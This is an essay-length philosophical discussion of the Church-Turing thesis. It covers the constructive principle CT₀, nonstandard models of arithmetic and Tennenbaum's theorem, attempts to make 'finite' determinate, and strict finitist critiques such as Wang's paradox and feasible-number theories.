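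CT₀ refutes only the general claim that every program either halts or does not halt, which to a constructive mathematician means that there is a method for telling which programs halt. Read that way, the conclusion is much less surprising, because it is Turing's result about the halting problem, stated in a language in which "or" requires us to be able to find out which alternative holds. It does not follow that some particular program neither halts nor fails to halt. If a program did not halt, then "it does not halt" would be true, so it is contradictory to deny both.

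The thesis of 1936 begins with a function whose values a person could find by an effective method, whereas CT₀ begins with "for every x there is a y". A classical mathematician thinks that for every program x there is a correct answer y, 1 or 0, to whether x halts, even though no method finds all the answers. For her, the first half of CT₀ is true in this case and the second half is false, so she rejects CT₀. She can still accept the thesis of 1936, which does not apply to the halting problem because no effective method solves it.

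Reading "for every x there is a y" constructively brings CT₀ closer to the Church-Turing thesis, but the two still differ. A constructive proof supplies a method, while the thesis covers only methods that need no insight. If Gödel was right that there may be finite procedures that depend on understanding abstract terms, a constructive mathematician might accept one as a method even though no program matches it. Only CT₀ excludes this possibility. Smith reports that intuitionists commonly reject CT₀ as too strong, and he agrees with Horsten that this doesn't count against the ordinary thesis.

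A theorem that Horsten credits to the logician Anne Troelstra shows that CT₀ conflicts with classical mathematics less than it might seem to. A standard translation of classical statements into intuitionistic arithmetic inserts double negations, so that "A or B" becomes roughly "it is not the case that neither A nor B". If Heyting arithmetic together with CT₀ proves the translation of a statement, then classical Peano arithmetic proves the statement itself. Horsten saw this as weak evidence that assuming the ordinary thesis adds nothing to classical mathematics. Smith replies that if the theorem had failed, we would have concluded that CT₀ was too strong and kept our confidence in the thesis, so it is hard to see how the theorem could support the thesis.

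Horsten also considered a way to state the missing condition within classical arithmetic. Shapiro had devised a system with a symbol □ that means roughly "it is knowable that", unlike the □ for "necessarily" in the account of potential infinity. The principle then begins:

□∀x∃y □A(x, y)

This means roughly that we can know that, for every x, there is a y of which we can know that A(x, y). The halting problem is no longer an obvious counterexample, because when a program never stops, we may be unable to know that it never stops. Like Mostowski's proof, the formula adds a condition about knowledge to exclude answers that exist but nobody could recognise. Smith thinks the formula has little to recommend it, partly because it is unclear what it means to know A(x, y) when x and y are variables rather than particular numbers.

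## What "finitely many steps" means

Constructive and classical mathematicians disagree about how one can show that a computation ends, but both assume that "ends after finitely many steps" has a definite meaning. The Church-Turing thesis also assumes this, since both an effective method and a Turing machine must reach the result in finitely many steps. Yet no list of first-order axioms can fix the meaning of "finitely many". If the phrase could mean more than one thing, there might be no fact about which functions are computable.

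### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

Peano arithmetic describes how 0, "add one", addition and multiplication behave. It also has an induction axiom for each arithmetical formula: if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A model is a collection, with operations on it, that satisfies all these axioms. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. A nonstandard model contains a copy of the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than all of them.

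A short argument shows that nonstandard models exist. We add a new name, c, and infinitely many new axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A formal proof has finitely many lines, so a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms. If the strongest of these were c > 1,000, we could let c be 1,001. Every axiom in the proof would then be true, so the proof could not end in a contradiction. The whole list is therefore consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number.

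The axioms prove that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so c has a predecessor c − 1, which has a predecessor c − 2, and so on. If any of these were ordinary, c would be too, because the sum of two ordinary numbers is ordinary. The axioms also prove that every number is even or odd, so either c or c − 1 has a half, which is also larger than every ordinary number. According to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013), there are as many different countable nonstandard models (ones whose elements we could list as first, second, third and so on) as there are real numbers.

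The induction axioms do not rule out the extra elements, because they cover only properties that arithmetical formulas express, and in a nonstandard model no formula expresses "is an ordinary number". If one did, induction would make every number ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is. Even if we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, we could still add c in the same way.

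Baez (2016) points out in *Surprises in Logic* that it is circular to explain the ordinary numbers as those we reach by adding 1 to itself a finite number of times, because "finite number" here means an ordinary number.

### A program that halts only in a nonstandard model

Suppose a program checks every string of symbols, shorter ones first, to see whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. If it finds one, it prints 1 and halts. If the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof and the program runs forever. *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models* (2016) uses a program of this kind as an example.

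If the Peano axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they do not prove their own consistency, so they do not prove that the program runs forever. We can therefore add "the program halts" as an axiom without producing a contradiction, and by the completeness theorem the resulting axioms have a model. This model contains an element N for which "the program has halted by step N" is true.

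N cannot be an ordinary number. We can prove from the axioms, by calculation, what a program does in any ordinary number of steps, so the result is the same in every model. If N were a million, we could run the program for a million steps and find a proof of 0 = 1.

| Statement about the program | Standard model | This nonstandard model |
|---|---|---|
| It has halted by step 10 | false | false |
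| It has halted by step 10¹⁰⁰ | false | false |
| It has halted by some step | false | true |

The "proof" of 0 = 1 in this model has a length greater than any ordinary number, so nobody could write it out, and it is not evidence against the axioms.

The six-state machine that mxdys found halts in every model, because the number of steps it takes, though enormous, is an ordinary finite number. Whether a program halts can differ between models only if the program in fact runs forever.

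### One program that can print anything

The mathematician W. Hugh Woodin discovered a program whose output depends on the model to an extraordinary degree. Hamkins (2018), in *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm*, gives a simplified proof that such a "universal algorithm" exists. If the Peano axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, it has four properties:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program prints only finitely many numbers.
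2. In the standard model, it prints nothing.
3. For every finite sequence of numbers, there is a model in which it prints exactly that sequence.
4. If it prints some sequence in one model, we can extend that model to another in which it prints any longer sequence that begins the same way.

A simpler program with the first three properties shows how this is possible. It searches for a proof, from the Peano axioms, of a statement of the form "this program does not print exactly the sequence s", where s contains at least one number. (A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own text.) If it finds such a proof, it prints s and halts.

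Finding a proof would therefore make the proved statement false. True axioms never prove a false statement, so the program never finds a proof and never prints anything. So the axioms do not prove "this program does not print exactly 3, 1, 4", because the program would have found the proof. We can therefore add the axiom "this program prints exactly 3, 1, 4" without contradiction. In any model of the longer list of axioms, the program prints 3, 1, 4 after a nonstandard number of steps. The same argument works for any other sequence.

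After printing something, Hamkins's program searches for further proofs about itself, each time accepting only proofs from a smaller part of the axioms than before. The part can't keep shrinking forever, so the output is finite. A model in which the program prints 3, 1, 4 has an extension, with new numbers above all the old ones, in which it prints 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

The result also applies to functions. Hamkins writes that any function can become computable "if only the program is run inside the right model of arithmetic". That is, for any function f from numbers to numbers, there is a model in which one fixed program produces f(n) for every ordinary number n. This includes functions that no Turing machine computes, such as the function that gives 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not.

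This doesn't let real computers compute anything new, because a model is a mathematical structure and a physical computer can't run inside one. If we ran Hamkins's program on a real machine, it would print nothing however long we waited, because it would only ever have completed an ordinary number of steps. Even an accelerating machine would complete only the ordinary steps. The uncomputable function comes from choosing a model that already contains the answers, as do the deviant labels that reveal which programs halt.

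Baez notes that if it is not definite which numbers are ordinary, it may not be definite whether a program halts or which function it computes. The mathematician Edward Nelson took this doubt seriously and wrote that he no longer thought he knew what he had always meant by "finite".

The Church-Turing thesis might still hold as a general claim even if "finitely many steps" had a nonstandard meaning, because a person following an effective method could then take a nonstandard number of steps too. Turing's result about the halting problem would also still hold, because Peano arithmetic proves it and it is therefore true in every model of Peano arithmetic, although in some models a program gives the right answer about every ordinary program. But the thesis would no longer definitely separate the functions people can compute by rule from the ones they cannot.

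### Whether addition singles out the ordinary numbers

People calculate with numbers as well as state axioms about them. In 1959, the logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that neither addition nor multiplication is computable in any countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic. However we label the model's elements with ordinary numbers, no Turing machine given the labels of two elements will always print the label of their sum.

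The proof uses a variant of the halting problem. When run on their own text, some programs print 0, some print 1, and others do neither. A sorter is a program that always halts and answers "zero" for every program that prints 0, "one" for every program that prints 1, and either for the rest. No sorter exists, because if one did, we could write a program that runs the sorter on a given text and prints the opposite digit. When run on its own text, this program would print the opposite of the sorter's answer about it, so the sorter would be wrong.

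We can now show that computable addition in a nonstandard model would give us a sorter:

1. Choose an element d that is larger than every ordinary number. The axioms prove that some number c is divisible by the nth prime exactly when n is less than d and program n, run on its own text, has printed 0 by step d. The model therefore contains such an element c.
2. If program n really prints 0, it does so after an ordinary number of steps, so the nth prime divides c. If it prints 1, the nth prime does not divide c.
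3. Suppose a machine could add elements of the model. To test whether 7 divides c, it could try each element q in turn, adding seven copies of q and then a remainder from 0 to 6, until the total was c. The axioms guarantee that some q works, and 7 divides c only if the remainder is 0.
4. The machine could do the same for every ordinary prime, so it would be a sorter.

Since no sorter exists, no machine can add the elements. Lutz's *A theory which really doesn't have a computable model* gives as an example Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So in every model in which the search for a proof of 0 = 1 halts, nobody could carry out addition by rule.

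Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how arithmetic comes to be about the ordinary numbers. They argue that numbers are things we can calculate with, so an intended model must have a computable ordering and computable addition and multiplication. By the theorem, only the standard model and exact copies of it qualify. Benacerraf once required that the elements form a sequence with the same order as the ordinary numbers, and that this ordering be computable. Halbach and Horsten object that the first condition assumes what it is supposed to explain, and a computable ordering alone would not exclude every nonstandard model.

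Halbach and Horsten saw that this might be circular, since the usual definition of a recursive function already mentions natural numbers. They appeal instead to a practical notion of computability, which concerns rules for manipulating symbols. People can understand a procedure for checking whether a formula is well formed, or for identifying a mushroom, without any theory of numbers. But Tennenbaum's theorem is about recursive functions, so Halbach and Horsten need to assume that whatever is computable in the practical sense is recursive, which they acknowledge is the Church-Turing thesis. Their argument uses the thesis to pick out the ordinary numbers, so it would be circular if the thesis already required a definite notion of an ordinary number.

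Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, argue that the theorem relies on the notion of "finitely many". They compare it with a much easier theorem: if every element of a model has only finitely many elements below it, the model is standard. This would not reassure anyone who doubted that "finitely many" has a definite meaning. Tennenbaum's theorem uses the same notion because it refers to recursive functions, and a function is recursive if a computer could determine each value in some finite number of steps. Appealing to what we can compute in practice does not avoid the notion, because our actual abilities cover only fairly small numbers. To go further, we must speak of what we could compute "in principle", which means in any finite number of steps.

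Putnam had made a similar point about the claim that an ideal machine could go on counting forever. He wrote that "talk of what an ideal machine could do is talk within mathematics" (quoted in Nuno Maia, *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, 2019). Maia's own objection is different. Peano arithmetic has finite models with computable addition in a logic that tolerates some contradictions, so computable addition picks out the ordinary numbers only if we also insist on classical logic.

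The choice of addition matters too. *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (Duarte Maia, 2026) describes a theory that Fedor Pakhomov constructed in 2022, which is essentially Peano arithmetic with different basic symbols and has a computable nonstandard model. This doesn't refute Halbach and Horsten, since we do learn to add, but it means that being able to compute some set of basic operations would not be enough to rule out nonstandard models.

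The circularity matters less if nobody is trying to convince a sceptic. Horsten (2012), in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, assumes that we succeed in singling out the ordinary numbers and asks how we do it. Carrara, Plebani and Martino (2016), in Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof*, reply that computation still can't explain this, because understanding it already requires a notion that singles out the numbers. The method for adding works on numerals, which are finite strings of signs. Someone who understands that the method applies to every numeral already has a general notion of a finite string, and that notion is enough to pick out the ordinary numbers without addition.

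The philosopher Walter Dean at first tried to strengthen the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem. A program runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers a and k, it needs at most a·nᵏ steps on any input of size n. According to Button and Smith, Dean pointed out in 2002 that every set a Turing machine can decide counts as decidable in polynomial time in every nonstandard model. This is possible because a nonstandard value of a exceeds the running time for every ordinary input. He took this as a sign that "polynomial time" has the wrong meaning in such models. Button and Smith answer that the definition has its intended meaning only if a, k and n are ordinary numbers.

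Dean later rejected the argument and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He now holds that Tennenbaum's theorem suggests that, in a sense, parts of our vocabulary for computation are relative to a model. If so, we can't use "computable" to choose between models, because its meaning depends on which model we have chosen. That would explain why the argument from addition fails. But the argument fails even if "computable" has a single meaning, because it relies on the notion of "finite" it was supposed to explain. Someone who thinks "finite" is definite can say that a nonstandard model misrepresents which programs halt.

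### Field's appeal to time and space

An explanation of what makes "finite" definite would be more satisfying. In *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, Warren and Waxman (2016) argue that anyone who thinks every arithmetical statement has a definite truth value must explain this either by what people do or by how the world is. They doubt that what people do is enough. They argue that if a Turing machine could simulate human behaviour, a machine could list the theorems of any theory of arithmetic contained in our practice. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind settles every arithmetical statement.

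Warren and Waxman base this on "Church's thesis", but a claim about all human behaviour is a physical thesis, which goes further than the thesis about effective methods. If they are right that "finite" is indefinite, then so is their own premise that a Turing machine can simulate us. They rule out explanations that rely on abstract objects because they think such objects cannot explain facts about the natural world. That leaves explanations that rely on the physical world, and they consider a proposal by the philosopher Hartry Field the most plausible of these.

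Field's idea was that facts about time and space might fix what "finite" means. His main example concerns time, and he makes two assumptions about it: time has no limit in extent, and any series of events that has a first and a last member, with at least a second between any two, is finite. Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, sets out the equivalence that follows:

There are finitely many Fs if and only if we can pair each F with a different event from some series that has a first and a last event, and in which any two events are at least one second apart.

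Ticks of a clock could serve as the events. Ten apples are finitely many because we can pair them with ten ticks. The ordinary natural numbers are not finitely many, because pairing them with ticks would take an endless series, which has no last tick. If "event", "earlier" and "second" have definite physical meanings, a nonstandard reading of "finite" conflicts with the facts. That reading would require a series with a first tick, a last tick and a nonstandard number of ticks between them, and Field's assumptions exclude such a series.

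This proposal makes a mathematical notion depend on physics. If time lasted only 10¹⁸ seconds, no series could contain more than 10¹⁸ + 1 ticks, and a collection of 10¹⁹ things would wrongly count as not finite under the equivalence. The meaning of the Church-Turing thesis would then depend on cosmology, even though the thesis ignores a calculator's limits of time and paper. Field himself was uneasy about this, but wrote, "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy."

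The philosopher Charles Parsons asked why anyone would accept the assumption about time unless they had already ruled out nonstandard numbers on mathematical grounds. Franzen similarly objects that even if it is definite what an event is, "finite sequence of events" is no more definite than "finite sequence of numbers". Whatever we take "finite" to mean, we can read Field's assumption that way, and his conclusion will then hold in the same sense. So his argument doesn't show that "finite" has only one meaning.

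Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, agreed that his argument would not convince anyone who already thought "finite" was indefinite. He was writing for people who believe it is definite but are puzzled about how it could be, given that everything we accept about it has nonstandard models. He thought that if the physical assumptions are false, we must learn to live with "finite" being radically indeterminate. In a second message, Field added that "formally undecidable" would then be indeterminate too, so the doubt would extend beyond arithmetic to what can be proved.

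Another objection is that people understood numbers long before they had views about cosmology. Berry points out in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory* that Field's account covers only people who hold a true belief about the structure of time. The account also seems to imply that if time had a nonstandard structure, our number words would refer to nonstandard numbers, even if we had no evidence of this structure.

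Berry replaces the structure of time with possible coin flips. We take it to be physically impossible for induction to fail for a property such as "the nth flip landed heads". If an endless series of independent flips is physically possible, then any pattern of heads and tails is possible. If "number" referred to a nonstandard model, the flip for every ordinary number could land heads while all the other flips landed tails. The property would then hold of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n, but not of every "number". Induction would fail, so "number" cannot refer to a nonstandard model.

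This avoids making the numbers depend on how long time actually lasts, but it needs a definite notion of what is physically possible, including endless random sequences. Berry claims only that nonstandard models give people who accept such a notion no good reason to doubt that "number" is definite. Warren and Waxman (2019) argue in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth* that even if machines that perform infinitely many steps are possible, this would not explain why arithmetical statements have definite truth values.

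### Whether "finite" requires an infinite object

An object realist might answer that "finite" is definite because the set of all ordinary numbers exists and our word "number" refers to it. But set theory proves that nonstandard models exist too, so object realists who accept set theory would still have to explain why "number" refers to this set and not to one of those models. Button and Smith think the problem has then become the general one of how people can refer to abstract objects at all.

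An infinite object does not seem necessary either. If a program halts, the record of its run is finite, and "it halts" is true in every model. Nonstandard models matter only when a program runs forever, because "it halts" may still be true in some of them. For the thesis to set a definite boundary, "this program never halts" must be true regardless of those models. That is a claim about truth, which someone can accept without believing in an infinite set. A truth-value realist who rejects infinite objects accepts it, and so does a liberal potentialist, who takes it to mean that the program could not reach a halting state.

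The potentialist has to restrict "could" to what someone can reach from 0 by adding one number at a time, finitely often, because the word can also be read more broadly. In Hamkins's main potentialist system, a statement is possible if it is true in some extension of a model, and the extension may contain nonstandard numbers. In that sense, the search for a proof of 0 = 1 could halt. Mostowski's growing domains need the same restriction, since there must be one domain for each ordinary size and no others. Potential infinity therefore doesn't explain what "finite" means, though it lets us use the notion without a completed infinite collection.

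Carrara and colleagues conclude that "finite" is a basic notion that no system of axioms can capture. Their best argument is that doubts based on nonstandard models presuppose this notion, because the proof that such models exist relies on every formal proof having finitely many lines. If "finite" were indefinite, it would also be indefinite which strings are formulas or proofs, so it would be unclear what the Peano axioms are or what follows from them. This does not answer Warren and Waxman's question of how we acquired the notion. But it means that the thesis is no worse off here than formal logic, which sceptics need to state their doubts.

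Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, goes further and argues that even a nominalist who thinks there are only finitely many things should accept that arithmetic is definite in some sense. Phrases such as "there are exactly two" play the role of the numbers, so the argument does not need infinitely many objects. Its premises are principles of logic, such as the principle that if each of some things is determinately a certain way, then it is determinate that they all are. But the argument quantifies over such phrases, and Warren and Waxman would probably ask what makes this quantification definite, as they do about second-order logic. Goodsell's main result is also about arithmetical facts themselves and leaves open whether our words refer to them definitely.

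For a classical mathematician, if "finite" has a definite meaning, then it is definitely true or false that each run halts. Constructive mathematicians need not accept this conclusion. As Franzen mentions, an intuitionist can accept that the natural numbers are fully definite without accepting that every statement about them has a definite truth value. An intuitionist can therefore use the thesis with a definite standard for what counts as a finished run, without assuming that every program either halts or runs forever.

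## Strict finitism and the loss of large numbers

Classical mathematicians, potentialists and constructive mathematicians all count a run of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps as finite. Strict finitists, or ultrafinitists, think this use of "finite" is too broad. They accept only numbers and constructions that people could reach in practice, so they reject potential infinity as well as actual infinity. Their objection to the Church-Turing thesis starts with the words "in principle", which allow an effective method to take more steps than anyone could ever carry out.

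### From "in principle" to "in practice"

In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), the philosopher Michael Dummett argued that strict finitism is incoherent, but he also explained why it is hard to dismiss. Constructive mathematicians argue against platonists that we learn mathematical language by learning to calculate and prove, so its meaning cannot go beyond what we can construct. Strict finitists turn this argument against constructive mathematicians. They say that all our training consists of constructions we can carry out in practice, so it cannot teach us what it would mean to carry out one with 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

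Dummett knew of only one person who had tried to rebuild mathematics on this basis, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Yessenin-Volpin. In *Le programme ultra-intuitionniste des fondements des mathématiques* (Ésénine-Volpine 1961, the French spelling of his name), he rejected the infinite sequence of natural numbers and worked instead with "natural sequences". These start at 0, and every member has a successor. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026) compares his idea to childhood, which ends even though a child is still a child a moment later.

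The logician Harvey Friedman once asked Yessenin-Volpin where the numbers stop being real in the series 2¹, 2², 2³, …, 2¹⁰⁰. Yessenin-Volpin said almost at once that 2¹ was real. He said the same of 2² after a slight delay, and waited longer before each further answer. Friedman realised that Yessenin-Volpin would always say yes, but would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long to answer for 2¹⁰⁰ as for 2¹. If the first answer took a second, the last would take about 4 × 10²² years. In *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism*, Hamkins (2025) sees a kind of potentialism in this exchange, because the strict finitist will accept more numbers if we wait longer.

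Which numbers we can reach also depends on how we write them. Nobody could write 10^(10¹⁰) in ordinary decimal notation, because it has more than ten billion digits. With exponents, we can write it in a few symbols, but we still can't write most of the smaller numbers, because they have no short expression. Dummett concludes that strict finitists must replace the single series of natural numbers with many collections, one for each notation.

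The mathematician Doron Zeilberger believes that the physical and the mathematical universe are both finite. Zeilberger (2026), in *Ultrafinitism*, shows what this does to calculus. To find the derivative of x², we work out

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

and usually let h shrink to zero, which gives 2x. Zeilberger takes h to be a smallest distance that never reaches zero, so for him the derivative is 2x + h. He adds that h is so tiny that we can ignore it in every application.

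Zeilberger spoke at a conference on strict finitism at Columbia University in April 2025. The announcement, Columbia University's *Ultrafinitism* (2025), asked whether there is a fact about whether 10^(10^(10+1)+1) + 1 is prime, even if no person or computer could ever find out. The mathematician András Kornai answered the question in his talk. The number is 1 more than an odd power of 10, and 11 divides every such number (11, 1,001, 100,001 and so on), so it is not prime. The proof takes one line, although the number has about 100 billion digits. This does not show that the number exists, but anyone who denies its existence has to explain what the proof is about.

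The conference did not produce an agreed theory. Hamkins distinguishes two approaches. Some strict finitists describe "feasible" numbers, which always have a feasible successor but never reach, say, 2¹⁰⁰. Others, including Zeilberger in his Columbia talk, propose that there is a largest number.

### Wang's paradox

Dummett's objection concerns the first approach. It starts from an argument that he named after the logician Hao Wang:

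1. 0 is small.
2. If n is small, then n + 1 is small.
3. Therefore, every number is small.

If a number is "small" when someone could in practice write out its decimal numeral, then the first line is true and the third is false. The second also seems true, since it would be odd if we could write the numeral for one number but not for the next.

Strict finitists reply that they accept a proof only if someone can check it in practice, and this one would require applying the second line an enormous number of times to get from 0 to a number that is clearly not small.

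Dummett tries to block this reply by redefining "small". He calls a number n "apodictic" if a proof that we can take in could have n steps. Suppose we can take in a proof with 1,000,000 steps but not one with 1,000,100. Now let "n is small" mean that n + 100 is apodictic. Starting from 0, we can prove in about 1,000,000 steps that 1,000,000 is small. We can take in this proof, but its conclusion is false because 1,000,100 is not apodictic.

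In *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, Magidor (2007) offers two replies. The first is that strict finitists can reject the second line. If we keep adding grains of sand to one side of a balance, some grain will tip it, even though one grain hardly seems able to make a difference. In the same way, our reading speed and lifespan limit the proofs we can check.

Her second reply grants Dummett the second line but questions the example. Strict finitists may doubt that adding 100 steps could ever turn a proof we can clearly check into one we clearly cannot. Dummett says we can then use a number larger than 100. But that number must also be apodictic, because otherwise not even 1 would count as small and the argument could not start. He therefore needs two apodictic numbers whose sum is not apodictic.

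Strict finitists cannot show by doubling that some number is within reach while its double is not. They share the constructive view that we may assert that such a number exists only if we can say which one it is, and "apodictic" is too vague for that. So it is not enough that the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on starts within reach and ends at 2¹⁰⁰, which is certainly out of reach.

Both replies seem to work, but the first is harder to accept. Someone who rejects the second line accepts that at some point one more step is impossible, and the same problem arises for a tape that can always grow by one more square.

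### Theories of feasible numbers

In 1971, the logician Rohit Parikh gave feasible numbers a formal theory. Arteche (2021), in *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity*, presents its main axioms as follows, with F(n) for "n is feasible":

F(0)

∀n (F(n) → F(n + 1))

¬F(2²⁰⁰)

These axioms are inconsistent with ordinary arithmetic. But if we apply the second axiom once for each number, reaching the contradiction takes 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) steps. Parikh called such a theory "almost consistent" because nobody could write out the proof of a contradiction.

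For a limit of 2²⁰⁰ this is too optimistic, because the logician George Boolos found a much shorter proof. Applying the second axiom twice shows that n + 2 is feasible whenever n is. Applying that result twice gives n + 4, repeating the step gives n + 8, and so on. After 200 doublings, n + 2²⁰⁰ is feasible whenever n is, and since 0 is feasible, so is 2²⁰⁰. A technique due to Robert Solovay can shorten such proofs even more. The contradiction is therefore too long to derive in practice only if the limit is vastly larger than 2²⁰⁰, but then the theory does not rule out numbers that nobody could count to.

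Arteche also objects that a short argument from outside the theory shows that it is inconsistent. Strict finitists could answer that reasoning about the theory must be feasible too. Hamkins points out that this looks circular, since we would have to know what is feasible before we could state the theory of feasibility. But he thinks the charge of circularity applies equally to ordinary arithmetic. The usual rules for forming expressions allow 1 + 1 + … + 1 with 2¹⁰⁰ ones, which nobody could ever write, so they already assume large numbers. He calls the dispute a standstill.

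A theorem of Kreisel's suggests another way to avoid the contradiction, which is to weaken the last axiom to "some number is not feasible", without naming one. The theory then has nonstandard models, in which the infeasible numbers can lie beyond all the ordinary ones. Arteche notes that these models contain the complete infinite series of ordinary numbers, so a strict finitist cannot appeal to them.

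Yamada (2026), in *Overview of Strict Finitistic Logic*, changes the logic instead of the axioms. He reconstructs a semantics that the philosopher Crispin Wright sketched in 1982, in which a model is a branching tree of the ways a person's work might go. At each stage, the person has verified only finitely many basic facts. "If A, then B" means that whenever the person has verified A, they can verify B at that stage or a later one. "Not A" means that the person does not verify A anywhere in the tree. Because B may come later than A, we can no longer infer B from A and "if A, then B". We can infer only that it will always remain possible to verify B.

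In this logic, the three claims behind Wang's paradox can all hold together: 0 is constructible in practice, the successor of every constructible number is constructible, and some number is not constructible. The logic is therefore consistent, but it may not give strict finitists what they want, because the number that is not constructible cannot be 10¹⁰⁰. If 0 is verified at the first stage, the second claim guarantees a later stage at which 1 is verified, then one for 2, and so on. The number that is not constructible therefore has to lie outside the series 0, 1, 2, …, like the extra elements of a nonstandard model. Strict finitists might object to my "and so on", but Yamada describes his models in classical mathematics, which allows it.

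Yamada also formalises a principle connecting the two kinds of possibility, under which we can verify a statement in principle if and only if we could verify it in practice with some finite extension of our cognitive resources. This fits the definition of an effective method well, since a person could complete a long truth table given enough extra time and paper. But the principle sets no limit on the size of this finite extension, so anyone who uses it to explain the Church-Turing thesis accepts a potential infinity.

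Positing a largest number avoids Wang's paradox, because that number has no successor. Hamkins sets out a theory of this kind, in which two numbers have a sum or product only if the result does not exceed the largest number. He objects that any stopping point is arbitrary. Suppose the largest number is 100. We can still write strings of five digits, from 00000 to 99999, and add and multiply them by the methods taught in school, which require only sums and products of small numbers. So someone whose numbers stop at 100 can calculate with strings that behave like the numbers up to 99,999. Starting from 99,999, the same method gives a larger limit.

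### Halting on a tape of fixed length

In *Opinion 125*, Zeilberger (2012) applied strict finitism to Turing machines. He called the notion of a Turing machine flawed because it assumes an infinite tape, and the halting problem "meaningless, as stated". In his view, we should limit a machine's memory to some finite size M and ask whether it halts in fewer than N steps.

A small example shows how much this changes. Suppose a machine has 10 states, 2 symbols and a tape of 10 squares. At any moment, its state, the square it is scanning and the symbols on the tape determine everything it will do. There are

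10 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400

such configurations. If the machine has not stopped after 102,400 steps, it must have been in some configuration twice. It will then repeat the same steps forever. So we can decide whether it halts by running it for 102,400 steps, and a similar limit exists for every machine with a tape of fixed length.

The machine could not do this for itself, because counting to 102,400 in binary takes 17 digits and its tape has room for only 10, which is enough to count to 1,023. A checker also needs space to track what the other machine is doing.

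This difficulty is general, as an adaptation of the proof that no program solves the halting problem shows. Suppose a program D correctly decides halting for every machine whose tape has at most M squares. We build a program C that runs D on C's own text and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D prints "halts", C moves back and forth between two squares forever. D would be wrong about C if C's whole run fit on M squares, so C must need more than M squares. In a universe with a longest possible tape, a program that correctly decided halting for all machines would leave too little room to run C.

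Zeilberger allows M to remain a symbol, provided that it stands for something finite. But if we treat N the same way, the original problem comes back, because a program that fails to halt within N steps for every finite N never halts. Hamkins makes a related point about the finite number systems {0, 1, …, n}. A program never halts exactly when it halts in none of them. If a computer could list all the statements that are true in every one of these systems, we could use the list to solve the halting problem, so no computer can. The problem is therefore unsolvable because it covers every finite size at once, and no single tape has to be infinite. Zeilberger can avoid this only by choosing a particular N, and then a program that counts as not halting may halt at step N + 1.

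### Trivial, false or impossible to state

Strict finitists can rely on a table of a function's values only if someone could write it. This limits their use of the argument that the Church-Turing thesis is trivial if there is a largest number, because a machine's table could then list all of a function's values. The modest thesis may seem trivial in a finite universe for the same reason. A function that assigns yes or no to every string of 200 binary digits has 2²⁰⁰ values, which is too many to write. A strict finitist therefore has no reason to say that its table exists, although a classical mathematician can.

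The thesis could also be false if we apply practical limits to both the person and the machine. Turing's machine needs more steps than the person it imitates. Suppose that no run can have more than 10²⁰ steps, and that the machine takes five steps for each of the person's. A calculation that takes the person 10²⁰ steps would then take the machine 5 × 10²⁰, which is over the limit. Turing's argument works however many squares the person can see at once, because the machine can always take more time. A fixed limit would make the number of squares matter, and the thesis would fail for a reason that has little to do with computability.

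Strict finitists may say that nobody can state the thesis, since they do not accept "all numbers" or "any finite number of steps". That goes too far if we use the nominalist's version, which is about rules and tables. The table for adding decimal numerals is short, and we can compare its results with the school method on any numerals we can write. The proof against a halting checker is also short. If the checker prints "halts" and C starts to move back and forth, C soon returns to an earlier configuration, which shows that it will not stop. If the checker takes too long to answer, it is no use in practice.

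A strict finitist can therefore keep the thesis as the claim that whenever someone writes down a rule, someone can write a machine table that gives the same outputs on the inputs we can handle. The strict finitist gives up the claim that the outputs match on every input, however long.

Casares (2012), in *Proof of Church's Thesis*, tries to derive the whole thesis from the fact that people are finite. His argument has four steps:

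1. What is effectively calculable is what a person can calculate.
2. A person's ability to follow rules is that of a universal Turing machine with a finite tape.
3. If a machine with a finite tape completes a computation, the same machine with an endless tape completes it too.
4. So a Turing machine can compute whatever is effectively calculable.

Casares defends the first step by arguing that each move in a calculation either obeys the rules, in which case we can follow it, or is a mistake. The third step is sound, because extra tape makes no difference to a run that never uses it. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that people cannot calculate anything a Turing machine cannot. Following Post, Casares regards this assumption as a law of nature and accepts that someone might refute it.

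Casares's argument also covers only the particular calculations that people complete, not functions. This follows from his own point that a finite universal machine is not really universal, because it fails where a machine with a longer tape succeeds. The result for particular calculations is trivial, since we can build any one answer into a machine's table. To reach a conclusion about a function such as "add one", he has to imagine the same person with more and more memory, which a strict finitist would not allow.

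### Where the limit might lie

Few strict finitists say how large numbers can get. In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) proposes that the size of the mathematical universe lies between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰, far below the 10^(10¹⁰) he attributes to Parikh. For the lower bound, he estimates that simulating about 500 people, with their memories and a shared culture, would need one exabyte of storage, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits.

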